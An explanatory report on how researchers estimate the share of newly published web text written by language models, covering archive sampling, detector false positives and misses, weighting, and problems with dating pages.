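# Estimating how much newly published web text is machine-generated: archive samples, text detectors and the correction for detector error

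## What exactly is being estimated?

Language models are computer programs that produce prose on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, people have used them to write a growing share of the text on the web. Nobody can count that share directly, because nobody has a list of all web pages and a page carries no reliable mark of whether a person or a model wrote it.

The lack of a complete list of web addresses is an old problem. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (2012) used four samples of 1,000 addresses each because nobody can discover every address that exists. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the web as "not an enumerable population at any point in time". Even when the author of a single text is available to answer questions, it can be unclear whether a machine wrote it. In October 2026 the Caine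 Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as machine text. The author denies using AI, and the matter was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

Researchers therefore use a web archive as a substitute for the whole web. They also rely on a text detector, a program that judges from the wording whether a language model wrote a text, because they lack direct knowledge of the author. Published estimates for 2026 range from 10% of English-language pages, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center, to 49.9% of new English-language articles, from the search-marketing firm Graphite. Search Engine Journal attributes most of that gap to differences in what the two groups sampled.

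The machine-generated share of new web text matters because people read the web and developers train new language models on it. Some researchers fear "model collapse", a decline in quality when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also wanted to estimate this share to test public beliefs about machine text. In their survey of US adults, 83% leaned towards agreeing that distinct individual writing styles are disappearing from the web. They compared month-by-month estimates of the machine-generated share with a measure of style and found no statistically significant link.

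### Archives, captures and crawls

A web archive is a collection of copies of web pages, each with the date the archive took it. Each copy is called a capture, so a page that the archive has copied five times has five captures, which may all differ. A crawl is one round of collection, in which a program called a crawler fetches pages and stores them.

The studies draw on two archives, the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, runs the Wayback Machine. According to the library's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025), the Wayback Machine has saved pages since 1996 and passed one trillion in October 2025. Edwards (2026), who manages the library's infrastructure, says it saves 800 million pages a day. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that gives its archive the same name, crawls the public web roughly once a month and publishes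 each crawl as a separate snapshot. Its November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages.

Each snapshot mixes old pages with new ones. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages fetched between 2 and 18 June. Of these, 479 million, a little under a quarter, came from addresses the crawler had never visited before, though such an address may still lead to an old page. A snapshot also leaves out much of what is online. When a page rarely changes, the crawler fetches it less and less often (Common Crawl, 2026), and most pages behind a login are not collected.

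### What a detector returns

A text detector scores the text of a page. Open Pangram, the detector that Bestvater and colleagues ran, returns a number between 0, for text written entirely by a person, and 1, for text written entirely by a model. To turn scores into a count, researchers pick a threshold and flag every page on the machine side of it. The Pew Research Center team set theirs at 0.2. Other detectors sort text directly into classes such as human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated.

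Some detectors classify pages by how predictable the wording is and others by patterns in labelled examples, but all of them make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written page that the detector flags. A false negative, or miss, is a machine-written page that it fails to flag. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a study runs a detector on 1,000 pages and somebody knows who wrote each one, which never happens in practice.

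| True author | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 240 | 60 (misses) | 300 |
| Person | 14 (false positives) | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 254 | 746 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written pages that the detector flags, here 14 of 700, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of machine-written pages that it fails to flag, here 60 of 300, or 20%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate (98%), and sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate (80%). The true share of machine text in this sample is 30%, but the detector flags 25.4%. With real pages, researchers see only the bottom row of the table, 254 flagged pages and 746 unflagged pages, and can't tell from it which 14 flags are wrong or which 60 unflagged pages are machine-written.

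The false positive rate is the share of human pages that are flagged, but it is easily misread as the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, 14 of 254 flags are wrong, or 5.5%. This share rises as machine text gets scarcer, because there are more human pages to flag by mistake and fewer machine pages to catch. In *DeGenTWeb*, a study of whole websites, He and Govindan (2026) consider a case in which 5% of sites are mostly machine-written. Even with a false positive rate of only 1% and no misses, about one flagged site in six would be human-written.

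### Four choices of definition

Even with a perfect detector, "the share of the web written by AI" is undefined until researchers specify which pages and languages to include, what unit to count, and how much machine involvement makes a text AI-written.

The new-page share is the percentage of pages published in a given period that are machine-generated, while the standing share is the percentage of all pages in a crawl, old and new, that are machine-generated. The standing share is lower because very little text from before late 2022 came from a language model. Bestvater and colleagues estimated both from one crawl with one detector. In July 2026, 10% of all the English-language pages in their sample showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release. The 35% figure is weaker because only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date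 in their code. It is therefore based on at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 sampled pages, and the Pew Research Center team warns that pages with dates are not a random subset of the web.

The unit of an estimate can be a page, a site, a word or a reader's visit. He and Govindan estimate the share of sites where most or all of the prose came from a model. They found that such sites made up 20.9% of the Common Crawl sites they classified from January to July 2026, and 13.6% of the sites in Bing's results for how-to searches in 2025. This method gives a site with 15 pages the same weight as one with 15,000. The wording of an estimate does not always match its unit. For example, Dolezal and colleagues write of "websites" but score single pages.

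Visits would be the natural unit for measuring what people read. Visokay and colleagues approximate them with PageRank, a score computed from the links between sites, which can be read as the share of time that somebody clicking links at random would spend on each site. The most central sites, about 900 in each crawl, account for 4.2% of pages and 30.2% of exposure by this measure from 2019 to 2026. In August 2026 an estimated 11.6% of the pages on these sites contained machine text, against 27.5% in the least central tier, so a share weighted by exposure should be lower than one that counts every page once. Counting words would probably raise the figure, because the estimated share is 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for pages of under 150. Some of that difference may be an artefact, since detectors do worse on short text and Visokay and colleagues assume the same miss rate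 at every length.

Estimates also differ in whether they count AI-assisted text, which a person wrote but a model edited or partly wrote, along with AI-generated text, which comes wholly from a language model. Visokay and colleagues count a page that a person drafted and a chatbot then polished, because their definition covers text that a model has revised. He and Govindan aim to exclude such pages. To check that their method did so, they built 328 test sites of human prose rewritten by a model, and it mislabelled one to three of them in each trial. Dolezal and colleagues combine AI-generated and AI-assisted text in their best-known figure, about 35% of new pages by mid-2025.

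Language changes the estimate by a similar amount. For August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English and about 24% of pages in all languages. The non-English estimate is the least certain, ranging from roughly 13% to 18% depending on the model's assumptions. Dolezal and colleagues and Bestvater and colleagues kept only English pages, so neither result describes the web as a whole.

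### One web, three shares

A hypothetical web of 10,000 English-language pages shows how much the answer can change with the definitions alone. In this example, everyone knows the author of every page, so no detector is involved.

| | AI-generated | AI-assisted | Person alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published this year | 500 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Older | 200 | 200 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| All pages | 700 | 500 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

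Of the 2,000 pages published this year, 800 (40%) were written with some involvement from a model, and 500 (25%) were written outright by one. Of all 10,000 pages now online, 1,200 (12%) had some model involvement. All three percentages are correct, but they answer different questions, and a newspaper could print any of them under the same headline.

The 40% and the 12% are tied together by simple arithmetic. The standing share is an average of the share among new pages and the share among older ones, weighted by how many pages there are of each:

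$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 12\%$$

If people publish at the same rate for another year, models again write or help write 40% of the new pages, and no old pages disappear, the standing share rises from 12% to about 17% (2,000 of 12,000). The standing share can therefore rise while the new-page share stays flat. Visokay and colleagues found that the standing share kept rising from early 2025 to early 2026. This need not conflict with Graphite's finding, as they report it, of a roughly stable machine share among new English articles over the same months.

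### The target as a formula

For newly published text, the quantity to estimate is

$$\text{new-page share} = \frac{\text{machine-written new pages in the defined population}}{\text{all new pages in the defined population}}$$

The true share is the fraction of new pages in a defined population that are machine-written, and it has no definite value until each of these terms is defined. The definition of "machine-written" needs to specify whether machine-assisted text counts. "New" needs a period and some way of dating a page. The "defined population" needs a language, a rule about which pages a crawler can reach, and usually a minimum length, since detectors are unreliable on a few lines of text. Visokay and colleagues require at least 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of the captures in the 71 Common Crawl snapshots they used qualify.

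The 35% reported by Dolezal and colleagues is the share of new pages that their detector flagged, with no correction for false positives or misses. Their population is English-language pages in the Wayback Machine with at least one paragraph of 100 words or more. They treat a page as new in the month of its oldest capture, and they count it as machine text if the detector classes its longest paragraph as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

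## How is a sample of pages drawn from a web archive?

To draw a random sample, researchers need a list to draw from, called a sampling frame. A web archive's index can serve as one because it has an entry for every capture the archive holds. But engineers built these indexes to find a single page quickly by its address, not for sampling, and this causes several of the biases in the published samples.

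### What a line of the index holds

The standard index format is CDX. According to the Internet Archive's *CDX File Format*, each line summarises a single web document. The table shows most of one line in Common Crawl's version of the format, for a capture of Common Crawl's "get started" page. The values come from Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Address key | org,commoncrawl)/get-started | The address, rearranged for sorting |
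| Timestamp | 20251016192109 | Time of capture: 16 October 2025, 19:21:09 |
| File type | text/html | The capture is a web page, not an image or a script |
| Status | 200 | The server delivered the page successfully |
| Length | 12695 | Size of the stored record in bytes |
| Language | eng | English, as guessed by a program |

The line also holds a digital fingerprint of the content, the name of the archive file, and the position in that file where the capture begins. A researcher can use the file name and position to fetch a single page without downloading the rest of the crawl. The only date in the line is the date of capture, so researchers have to infer the publication date from other evidence.

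Common Crawl's crawler fetched the "get started" page twice in that crawl, two days apart, so the index has two lines for it. Other lines don't lead to a page. Thompson (2024) counted about 4.1 billion lines in the index for one crawl from 2023, in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*. Only 3.4 billion were successful fetches. The rest were redirects, errors and the small files in which sites give instructions to crawlers.

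Archives sort these lines by an address key that reverses the parts of the site's name, so that example.com/page becomes "com,example)/page". This groups all the pages of a site together, and all the captures of a page together in order of time. A program can then find any page by repeatedly halving the list. Thompson calculates that finding one address among about 3.6 billion lines takes about 33 comparisons.

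The Wayback Machine's index is sorted by address, not date, so researchers can't retrieve a list of all the pages it first captured in March 2025. They have to pick addresses first and then look up the earliest capture of each one. They also can't take a run of consecutive lines as their sample, because a few thousand neighbouring lines may all come from one site.

### The ZipNum file

In August 2021 the Wayback Machine's index had about 1.75 trillion lines, too many to search efficiently as a single file. The Internet Archive therefore compresses the index in blocks and keeps a second, much smaller index with one line from each block. pywb's *Indexing*, part of the manual for a program that replays archived pages, calls this arrangement ZipNum because some number of lines are zipped together. Common Crawl puts 3,000 lines in a block. The Internet Archive put about 6,000 in a block at the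 time, so its smaller index, the ZipNum file, contained roughly every 6,000th line of the full index.

For researchers this is a ready-made sample, small enough to work with. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, started from the August 2021 file, which had 292 million lines. They also describe its bias. Taking every 6,000th line gives each capture the same chance of selection, but it doesn't give each page the same chance. A page with *k* captures takes up *k* neighbouring lines, so

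$$P(\text{page is in the ZipNum file}) = \min\left(1, \frac{k}{6000}\right)$$

A page with one capture has a 1 in 6,000 chance of being in the file, a page with 600 captures has a 1 in 10 chance, and a page with 6,000 or more is certain to be included. The home page of example.com had 590,889 captures by April 2023, so it would take up about 98 lines of such a file.

Garg and colleagues point out that the bias affects whole domains as well as pages (a domain is the registered part of a site's name, such as example.com). Crawlers reach popular domains more often because more links lead to them, and people also ask the Internet Archive to save pages from them more often. A page on an obscure domain gets into the file only if it happens to be at the right place in a block.

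### From 1.75 trillion lines to 27.3 million addresses

Garg and colleagues wanted to know how long web pages last, so they needed pages from every period. They aimed for a million addresses first archived in each year from 1996 to 2021. Dolezal and colleagues later adapted the procedure to measure machine-generated text, though some of its steps suit the original question better.

| Step | What remained | Reason |
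|---|---|---|
| Take every 6,000th index line | 292 million lines | The full index is too large to handle |
| Remove repeated addresses | 285 million addresses | A page with many captures can appear more than once |
| Remove malformed addresses | 282.7 million | Some entries have no valid site name |
| Keep addresses that look like web pages | 222 million | The index also lists images, scripts and style sheets |
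| Set popular domains aside | 107 million | They would have taken up about half of the lookups |
| Check the file type of the first capture | 92 million | The form of an address is an imperfect guide to its content |
| Balance years and domains | 27.3 million | A few domains and the later years would otherwise dominate |

The ZipNum file doesn't give the file type, so Garg and colleagues had to look up each address in the full index. The lookups for 107 million addresses took about 29 days. To limit the number of lookups, they first kept only addresses that ended in a slash, ".html" or another ending typical of web pages. Of the addresses they then looked up, 86% were web pages. The same lookup returned the date of the first capture, which they used to approximate when the page was created.

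The last step in the table departs furthest from a random draw. Because the archive holds few pages from the 1990s, the team added home pages of sites for which they had only found deeper pages. They also thinned out the domains at both ends of the size range. In a typical year nearly 70% of the domains in the sample had a single address. For most years the team discarded 90% of these, on the grounds that such domains are rarely visited, short-lived or by-products of large-scale crawling. For the large domains they used a logarithmic formula. If a domain has *N* addresses in a given year, the number kept is

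$$\min\left(N,\ \text{round}(K \log N + C)\right)$$

They set *C* to 1 and chose *K*, between 1 and 5, so that each year's sample had roughly a million addresses. With *K* = 2 and the natural logarithm, a domain with 100 addresses keeps 10, one with 10,000 keeps 19 and one with a million keeps 29. Large domains still contribute more than small ones, but the difference is much smaller. Across all years, google.com went from 1.8 million addresses to 459.

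Discarding nine in ten domains with a single archived address is reasonable for a study of how long pages last, because a million near-identical pages from one company would otherwise dominate the sample. It is riskier for a prevalence estimate. Visokay and colleagues found machine text most common on the least connected domains, so if most single-address domains are among these, discarding them would lower the estimate.

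### Monthly samples of new pages

Dolezal and colleagues used a ZipNum file from May 2025 and kept only addresses first archived since the start of 2022. They grouped these by month of first capture and aimed for 10,000 addresses per month, whereas Garg and colleagues had aimed for a million per year. Monthly samples suit this measurement because the share of machine-generated text has risen so quickly.

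They also changed the selection itself, allowing only one address per host instead of using the logarithmic formula. A host is the full name of a site, including any prefix, so news.example.com and shop.example.com are two hosts on one domain. They excluded addresses with more than three path segments (the parts between slashes) or more than two query parameters (the settings that follow a question mark). This rules out an article at example.com/2025/03/14/title, which has four segments, although blogs and news sites often use addresses of this form. The text for the detector comes from the first capture, so they required that capture to be a successfully delivered HTML page, not an error message.

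Finally, they shuffled each month's addresses before sampling. Without shuffling, the first 10,000 would have followed the order of the index, which lists every address ending in .asia before any ending in .com.

They don't list the cut to single-address domains among their changes, so it is unclear whether they kept it. They also don't describe any weighting to undo the effect of the ZipNum file. A page from 2023 that the archive has copied 60 times was still 60 times as likely to enter the pool as a page copied once.

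### A draw with known probabilities

Common Crawl publishes a complete index for each crawl, so Visokay and colleagues could draw from all the captures instead of using the ZipNum shortcut, and record each capture's chance of selection. For 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026, they drew domains first and then pages within those domains.

The researchers sorted the domains into six groups, or strata, before drawing any. They grouped them by PageRank, a link-based measure of how central a domain is. Each domain divides its score among the domains it links to, and a program repeats the calculation until the scores settle. If a domain with a score of 0.10 links to five others, it passes roughly 0.02 to each. One link from a widely linked domain can therefore raise a domain's score more than many links from obscure ones.

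| Stratum | Position in the PageRank ranking | Share of pages | Planned number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Highest 0.001% | 4.2% | 3,386 |
| Upper-middle | 0.001% to 0.01% | 5.1% | 2,370 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 9.4% | 2,740 |
| Lower-middle | 0.1% to 1% | 15.0% | 3,000 |
| Bottom | 1% to 10% | 28.3% | 3,748 |
| Tail | Lowest 90% | 38.0% | 4,756 |

The plan's quotas total 20,000 domains per crawl. A simple random draw of that size would usually contain no domains from the top stratum, because only one domain in 100,000 belongs to it. The plan instead sets a quota for that stratum larger than the roughly 900 domains in it, so the team took all of them and spread the unused places over the other strata.

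Visokay and colleagues averaged each stratum's share of pages and share of PageRank, and made the number of domains sampled from it proportional to the square root of that average. This was a compromise, since allocating domains by share of pages would have favoured the tail and allocating them by share of PageRank would have favoured the top. They then drew pages at random within each chosen domain, which gave about 72,000 usable pages per crawl and 5.1 million in all.

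This sample is deliberately lopsided, and a raw percentage from it would describe the sample and not the crawl. What makes it usable is that the team knows how lopsided it is. A page's chance of selection is the chance that its domain was drawn, multiplied by the chance that the page was drawn from its domain:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{domains drawn}}{\text{domains in the stratum}} \times \frac{\text{pages drawn}}{\text{pages in the domain}}$$

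A page's design weight is one divided by its probability of being drawn. (Visokay and colleagues use the term for the probability itself, but the usual meaning is the inverse.) In an invented example, researchers draw 5,000 of the 1,000,000 domains in the tail, and 10 of the 200 pages on one of those domains. Each of the 10 pages had a 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025 chance of being drawn, so its weight is 4,000, which means it represents itself and 3,999 pages outside the sample. On a top domain, which was certain to be chosen, they draw 50 of 50,000 pages, so each page drawn has a weight of 1,000.

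To estimate the share for the whole crawl, researchers add up the weights of the machine-written pages and divide by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the sample has 100 tail pages with a weight of 4,000, of which 30 are machine-written, and 100 top pages with a weight of 1,000, of which 10 are machine-written. The unweighted share is 40 of 200, or 20%. The weighted share is

$$\frac{30 \times 4000 + 10 \times 1000}{100 \times 4000 + 100 \times 1000} = 26\%$$

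Visokay and colleagues achieve the same goal differently, using a statistical model and the number of pages in each category of the crawl.

A sample drawn from Common Crawl snapshots has known selection probabilities, but it measures the standing share, not the new-page share. The Wayback Machine's long record of captures makes it easier to pick out new pages, but sampling through its ZipNum file does not record each page's chance of selection.

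### Counting hosts and counting pages

Sampling only one page per host can change the estimate more than any detector error. Suppose a web has 1,000 hosts and the author of every page is known.

| | Hosts | Pages per host | All pages | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hosts | 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 3,960 (40%) |
| Large hosts | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | | 109,900 | 13,960 |

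If researchers take one random page from every host, they can expect 396 machine-written pages from the small hosts and one from the large hosts, for a total of 397 out of 1,000 (39.7%). If they count all the pages, they get 13,960 out of 109,900 (12.7%). The first percentage is the chance that a machine wrote a random page from a random host, and the second is the chance that a machine wrote a page picked at random from all pages. Somebody who wants to know how many site owners have turned to language models needs a per-host figure, while a developer who collects every page to train a model needs the per-page figure.

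In principle, design weights can turn an average over hosts into an average over pages. Each sampled page would get a weight equal to the number of pages on its host. But the 10 pages from large hosts would then carry 91% of the total weight, and the estimate would be about as uncertain as one from 12 pages drawn at random, which is a good reason to draw many pages from large hosts, as Visokay and colleagues do.

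Dolezal and colleagues' procedure gives neither figure, because they applied the limit of one page per host after sampling from the ZipNum file. Suppose the invented web is a thousand times larger, with 990,000 small hosts and 10,000 large ones, and the archive has captured every page once. Each large host fills 10,000 index lines and is certain to be in the file, while each small host fills 10 lines and has a 1 in 600 chance. The file would contain all 10,000 large hosts but only about 1,650 small ones, and taking one page from each would give a machine-written share of 14.2%. The real figures depend on how many captures each host has, which Dolezal and colleagues don't report, so it is hard to tell whether their 35% is closer to a share of hosts or a share of pages.

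A limit of one page per host could raise or lower an estimate on the real web. Machine text is more common on obscure domains, which tend to be small, so giving them more influence should raise the figure. But the limit would also exclude nearly all the pages from some of the largest producers of machine text. He and Govindan found 18 sites, all earning advertising money for the same account, that together held more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow topic, such as eggs, and credited its articles to a fictitious author with a machine-made portrait. Under the limit, a sample could include at most 18 pages from these sites.

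He and Govindan, who estimate a share of sites, drew the hosts directly. They ran the name of every host in Common Crawl through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for a given name. They selected hosts by that number, so anyone can repeat the draw exactly. They selected about 1.3 million hosts but could classify only 117,069 (9%), because they needed 15 pages with enough English prose from each. Every small host in the invented web would fail that test. Their result describes sites with a fair amount of text, which may differ from the many sites with only a few pages.

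### Why pages from one site carry less information

A limit of one page per host does have a statistical advantage. Pages on the same site tend to have the same origin, human or machine, so ten pages from unrelated sites provide much more information about the web than ten pages from one site.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If a sample contains *m* pages from each site, then

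$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike pages on the same site are. It is 0 if two pages from one site are no more alike than two pages from different sites, and 1 if all the pages on each site are of the same kind. Dividing the number of pages by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independently drawn pages that would give the same precision.

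Suppose a study has 10,000 pages, 10 from each of 1,000 sites, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the sample is about as precise as 1,800 independent pages. If 30% of the pages are machine-written, the 95% margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points. Treating the pages as independent would give 0.9 points. If ρ were 1, the sample would be only as precise as 1,000 independent pages, one for each site. With one page per site, the design effect is 1 and no precision is lost.

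None of the studies reports ρ for machine text on the web, but the evidence suggests that it is well above zero. He and Govindan's method relies on pages of the same site being alike, since it judges a site by the combined scores of 15 of its pages. Visokay and colleagues expect pages of one domain to resemble each other, and they found that their detector's false positives also cluster within domains, probably because of site templates. Their model still treats pages in the same category as independent, because they thought that adding a parameter for each of 505,974 domains would require too much computation.

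They expect this to have little effect on their estimates, which seems right for the percentages themselves but not for the margins of error. Their sample has an average of 3.6 usable pages per domain in each crawl. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.3, and the part of the margin due to sampling would be about one and a half times as wide. The true factor could be larger, because the number of pages varies between domains, or smaller, because the categories in their model already capture some of the resemblance.

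Even sampling one page per host doesn't guarantee independent pages, because one owner can run many sites. Among the sites where He and Govindan found an advertising account or a sales-commission tag, 12% shared it with another site in the sample.

### Is any of these samples representative?

Dolezal and colleagues call their sample "representative" and write that their method is designed to approximate a uniform random draw from the publicly accessible pages archived in the period. They credit the method to Garg and colleagues, who make neither claim and write that there is "likely no such thing" as an unbiased or representative collection of web pages, because every collection reflects how, where and when somebody gathered it. Garg and colleagues recommend choosing which biases to reduce and disclosing the rest. Sawood Alam and Mark Graham of the Internet Archive co-wrote both papers.

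Garg and colleagues have the stronger argument. The draw is not uniform, because a page's chance of selection rises with the number of captures and falls with the number of other pages on the host. Pages whose addresses have a long path cannot be selected. These unequal chances bias the estimate because machine-written pages are more common on obscure domains.

"Representative" can have a precise meaning when it refers to an existing list. Common Crawl divides each crawl into 100 randomised segments, and Thompson tested how well single segments represent the whole. For a 2019 crawl, he ranked file types by frequency in each segment and compared the ranking with that of the full crawl. The correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. A random sample with recorded selection probabilities, like that of Visokay and colleagues, can represent a crawl in this sense. They claim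 only this, and refer to the "crawlable" web.

Even a random sample of a crawl can give a misleading estimate for the web, because the crawl may not represent the web. The choice of sampling frame (the list the sample is drawn from) can change the estimate a great deal. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) measured how common certain security flaws are in Common Crawl and in Tranco, a ranking of popular domains, and found markedly different rates. One type of flaw, in how sites label their content, affected 16.43% of the domains in Common Crawl and a much smaller share of those in Tranco.

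National registries keep complete lists of the domains under a country's ending, which allows a direct check of how many Common Crawl includes. *Who sets the consent signal* (2026), a study of how sites opt out of AI training, compared registry totals with the domains in Common Crawl's crawls of July to September 2026. The crawls contained 13.4% of registered German domains, 18.3% of Hungarian ones and 22.7% of Czech ones. Common Crawl probably misses a smaller share of pages than of domains, since many registered domains have no real site.

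Slovakia publishes its full list of domains, so the researchers could also draw 10,000 at random and visit the 7,746 that Common Crawl had missed. The same method would work for machine text, by running a detector on both groups of domains and comparing their shares of machine text. Their study was about permission signals, so it doesn't show whether the missing domains have more or less machine text.

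## Which new pages does the archive miss or misdate?

To estimate the share of new pages that are machine-generated, researchers need a publication date for every page in the sample, but most web pages don't carry a reliable one. Researchers can instead use the date of the archive's first capture, a date in the page's code, or a date sent by the web server. The choice affects which pages enter the estimate and how many old pages are mistaken for new ones.

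| Substitute date | Pages that have one | Main problem | Likely effect on the new-page share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capture | All archived pages | Crawlers find some pages years late | Too low |
| Date in the page's code | 10% to 15% | Probably favours articles and blog posts | Probably too high |
| Server's Last-Modified date | About 17% | Many servers send the current time | Too low |

### Substitutes for a publication date

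Dolezal and colleagues date each page by its first capture. This date can't be too early, because a crawler can't copy a page before it exists, but it can be years too late. A recipe published in 2014 but first captured in March 2025 counts as new in March 2025. Nearly all such older pages are human-written, so they lower the estimate. Suppose a quarter of the pages first captured in some month are older than ChatGPT. If the measured share of machine text is 35%, the share among pages that really are new is about 47% (0.35 ÷ 0.75).

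Shorter delays also matter while the machine-generated share is rising. In Dolezal and colleagues' series, the share rose from almost nothing in late 2022 to about 35% some thirty months later, a little over one percentage point a month. If crawlers found new pages six months late on average, each month's estimate would be about 7 points too low.

The first capture dates an address, but the text there may change later. If a site's owner replaces a 2019 article with a chatbot's rewrite, or somebody buys an expired domain and fills its home page with machine text, the archive already holds an earlier capture of that address. The new text therefore never enters the sample of new pages, which again lowers the estimate.

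Using the date in a page's code avoids the delay between publication and the first crawl. Publishing software often adds this date for search engines. News articles and blog posts usually have one, but many shop listings, forum threads and official forms don't, so a study that relies on these dates mostly samples articles. Because people use chatbots to write a lot of articles, the machine-generated share is probably higher among dated pages than among all new pages, although professional news lowers it. Site owners can also set any date they like, and some give old articles a later date to make them look new, which adds human-written text to the sample of new pages.

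The Last-Modified header gives the server's record of when a page last changed. Thompson found it on about 17% of successful fetches in two Common Crawl crawls, from 2019 and 2023. It works well for pages stored as finished files, but many servers assemble each page from a database on request, and the header then gives the time of the request. Thompson compared the header time with the request time for about 7.4 million pages that Common Crawl fetched on two days in September 2023. The two were identical to the second in 53% of cases and within three seconds in 70%. An article from 2012 on such a server looks new at every visit, so a new-page share based on this header would fall towards the standing share.

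(Thompson takes the pattern as evidence of a change from human authoring to "automatic generation". He means pages that a site's software puts together on request, whoever wrote the words, and his result says nothing about language models.)

Researchers could discard every header date that falls within a few seconds of the crawl. If the same proportions hold elsewhere, that would leave dates for about 5% of pages, mostly static files, which are probably more common on old and hand-built sites. Those dates can still be later than the date of publication, because correcting a typo in a page from 2010 gives it a new date.

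### The Pew Research Center's two figures

Bestvater and colleagues used the date in each page's code. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls made between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. They ran the body text through Open Pangram, and also ran 62,370 of these pages through a commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages they both checked. Since most pages are human-written, the detectors would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61.

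The two main figures from Bestvater and colleagues, 10% of all pages and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, come from the July 2026 crawl. Across all the 2026 crawls, the flagged share was 9.4% on .com domains, 4.6% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

The 10% and the 35% are compatible if roughly a quarter of the pages in the crawl are new. Let *n* be the share of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Assume that the detector flags 1% of older pages, about the rate it showed on .com pages crawled before the release, and that new pages without a date resemble new pages with one. Then

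$$0.35n + 0.01(1 - n) = 0.10, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{0.09}{0.34} \approx 26\%$$

That number is believable, because the web is more than thirty years old and the ChatGPT period covers less than four of those years. But the assumption about undated pages is doubtful, because whether a page has a date field depends on the site's software and the kind of page. If including undated pages lowered the flagged share of all new pages to 25%, *n* would be 37.5%, and if it lowered the share to 20%, *n* would be 47%. All of these combinations give the same 10% overall, so we can't use the 10% to confirm the 35%.

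Bestvater and colleagues compare their 35% with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found in the Wayback Machine. The match is weaker support than it looks, because Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages first archived around mid-2025, while Bestvater and colleagues' Pew figure covers everything dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when machine text was still rare.

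If the share rose steadily from zero to 35% by May 2025 and then stayed there, with the same number of pages published every month, pages from the whole Pew period would average about 23%. If the share kept rising at the same pace, they would average about 26%. The Pew figure is therefore about ten points higher than the Wayback Machine series implies. The gap may exist because dated pages contain more machine text than undated ones, or because late captures made the Wayback Machine series too low. The crawl may also hold more pages from recent months than from early ones, and the two teams used different detectors. Neither study provides evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

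### Pages that crawlers can't reach or may not copy

Crawlers don't have accounts, so the archive misses pages behind a login, and it also misses text inside phone apps. On a site with a paywall, crawlers may get only the first few lines of an article, or nothing. Bestvater and colleagues expect sites with paywalls and logins to be underrepresented in their samples. Visokay and colleagues note that Common Crawl lacks many of the major social media platforms, even where posts are publicly visible, but they make no claim about machine-generated text on those platforms.

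Site owners can also turn crawlers away, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the unwanted crawlers and the pages they should not visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, but a server can refuse to deliver pages to any crawler it recognises.

More news publishers have been limiting web archives' access to their sites because they fear that AI companies will use the archives to obtain their articles. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 news sites whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive in May 2026, up from 241 in January. Of the 382 sites, 342 were local outlets, and 93% were based in the United States.

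Part of this rise comes from the way they counted, because for May they searched for more crawler names and added sites from outside their original list of 1,167. Mark Graham of the Internet Archive told them that the Wayback Machine doesn't use one of the names, but they kept it because publishers block it in the belief that it does. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) likewise counts 23 major news sites that block ia_archiverbot, another name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. A site that blocks only an unused name loses no captures, so the counts are better evidence of what publishers want than of how many pages are missing.

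Some pages are archived but unavailable to researchers. According to WIRED, the *Guardian* lets the Internet Archive crawl its site but excludes its articles from the Wayback Machine's public pages and from the API that programs use to request captures.

Common Crawl faces similar pressure. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of its archive. In June the publishers' group Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting publishers' content and remove protected material from its existing datasets (Southern, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, 2026). Unlike a block, which affects only future crawls, removal would change old ones, so a team that repeated the Pew study in 2027 might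 draw its 2021 pages from a different list.

*More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now block AI crawlers by default and allow only those they have approved. Under that rule, a new research crawler starts out blocked, even if no publisher has heard of it.

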